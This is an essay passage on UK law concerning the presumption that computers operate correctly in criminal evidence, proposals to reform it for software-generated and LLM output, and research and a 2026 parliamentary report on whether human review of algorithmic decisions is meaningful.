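In criminal trials in England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the side relying on computer evidence to prove that the machine had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical and reasoned that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by bad data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

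EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side then has to prove that it was not. The subpostmasters prosecuted over Horizon's totals could seldom show a possible fault, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a consultation on changing the presumption. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, said that accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked" could devastate people's lives, Computer Weekly reported. The consultation closed that April. The ministry does not appear to have announced a decision since, so the presumption still stands.

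The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. Prosecutors would then not have to call an engineer to vouch for every photograph or text message. But the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. Horizon both recorded cash deliveries and generated the balance, and the duplicated delivery at the Dalmellington branch was an error in what looked like the recorded part.

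For a generative model, "working properly" is the wrong test.

| Output | What a fault-free run means | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility result | The program applied its rule to the figures | The rule or the figures |
| Facial recognition match | The software ranked the photographs by similarity | The top photograph may show a stranger |
| Fraud score of 0.15 | The model calculated the score as designed | The score may be badly calibrated, and even a good one leaves open whether this person committed fraud |
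| LLM summary | The software drew words from the model's probabilities | Any statement in the summary |

In the earlier example, an LLM working as designed labels the sister's £900 gift a loan 64% of the time. A prosecutor who relied on the presumption would establish only that the software had run correctly, not whether the money was a gift or a loan. The defendant could not rebut the presumption, because the software had not malfunctioned. The error also doesn't fit the Law Commission's reasoning, since it is not obvious and the bank statement the LLM received was accurate.

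Another rule of evidence helps only partly. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 generally requires proof that the information was accurate. That would deal with a clerk's typing error, but not with an LLM's bad summary of an accurate interview.

In a submission for the research project PROBabLE Futures (2025), Jorgensen and colleagues argue for moving the burden of proof to prosecutors and developers. They also want prosecutors to acknowledge that a probabilistic system's errors can be important evidence for the defence. Their position is the stronger one for generated text, where a court needs to know how often the system makes this kind of mistake on this kind of material, and whether the original document supports the statement. For a till receipt or a phone log, proof in every case would be expensive and seldom change a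 verdict, so a single rule for all computer evidence would probably work poorly for both kinds.

### Asking people to do what they do badly

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a biased tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether to use the tool at all.

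Green wanted to shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the tool was adopted.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the system and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Accounts of the crash stressed the pilots' errors, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

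A crash in Arizona shows why such blame can be partly fair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for lacking adequate ways to address its operators' complacency about the automation, a hazard that Parasuraman and others had described long before.

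Elish's account complicates the idea that heavier penalties will make reviewers check the computer's work. A heavy enough penalty for missing an error may lead a caseworker to check the transcript if she is able to, but no penalty will enable her to check fifty pages in ten minutes. If managers blame her more for a bad override than for a bad approval, a heavier penalty will make her defer to the computer more often. Albright gave a similar explanation for the Kentucky judges' behavior, that a recommendation protected them from blame.

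### What a reviewer is for

Green's objection is strongest when a reviewer's only job is to catch a tool's mistakes. The bail judges' overrides, which were mostly no better than chance, are good evidence for it. But reviewers can also use facts that a score leaves out, as the Colorado child-protection workers could, or consider questions that can't be settled by predicting reoffending, such as whether youth reduces blame.

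A reviewer also gives the claimant somebody to argue with. The claimant can explain that the £900 was a gift, produce her sister's letter and ask for reasons if the officer doesn't believe her. The officer doesn't have to be especially good at spotting errors for this to work, but the claimant has to know what the office relied on. The Home Office does not give asylum claimants details of its tools, which weakens this argument for human review in the cases where ministers rely on it.

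Defenders of review can also accept most of Green's evidence and reply that lawmakers should spell out the conditions that review must meet. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took this approach in a 2025 report (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The report identified common flawed assumptions about oversight and set out practical safeguards, but it is not binding. An enforceable version might require an office to keep the original documents one click away, limit the number of files reviewed per day, protect staff who override the computer, and publish the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch. An office that could not meet those conditions would have to stop calling its decisions human. With such rules, this reply would differ little from Green's own proposal, except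 that he would also let the public reject the tool.

### The parliamentary inquiry

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry begun in 2025. It concluded that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the committee's concern that the person may lack the information or independence to scrutinise the output. The committee also saw a risk that the certain tone of AI output would lead to unfairness, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

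The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI Bill, a single oversight body and a duty to tell people when AI is used in ways that significantly affect them. Developers would share responsibility with the organisations that use their systems, which partly addresses Elish's concern, since the law currently applies mostly to the user. The ICO had been less worried in its evidence, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

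The government has since replied that it would keep the existing framework under review, but made no commitment to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Ministers could carry out the committee's proposal on human reviewers without a new Act, because they already have the power to define meaningful involvement by regulation. The committee asked them to use that power to rule out token review. While Parliament was still debating the power, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that a government might instead use it to waive restrictions where a human could not practicably influence the technology.
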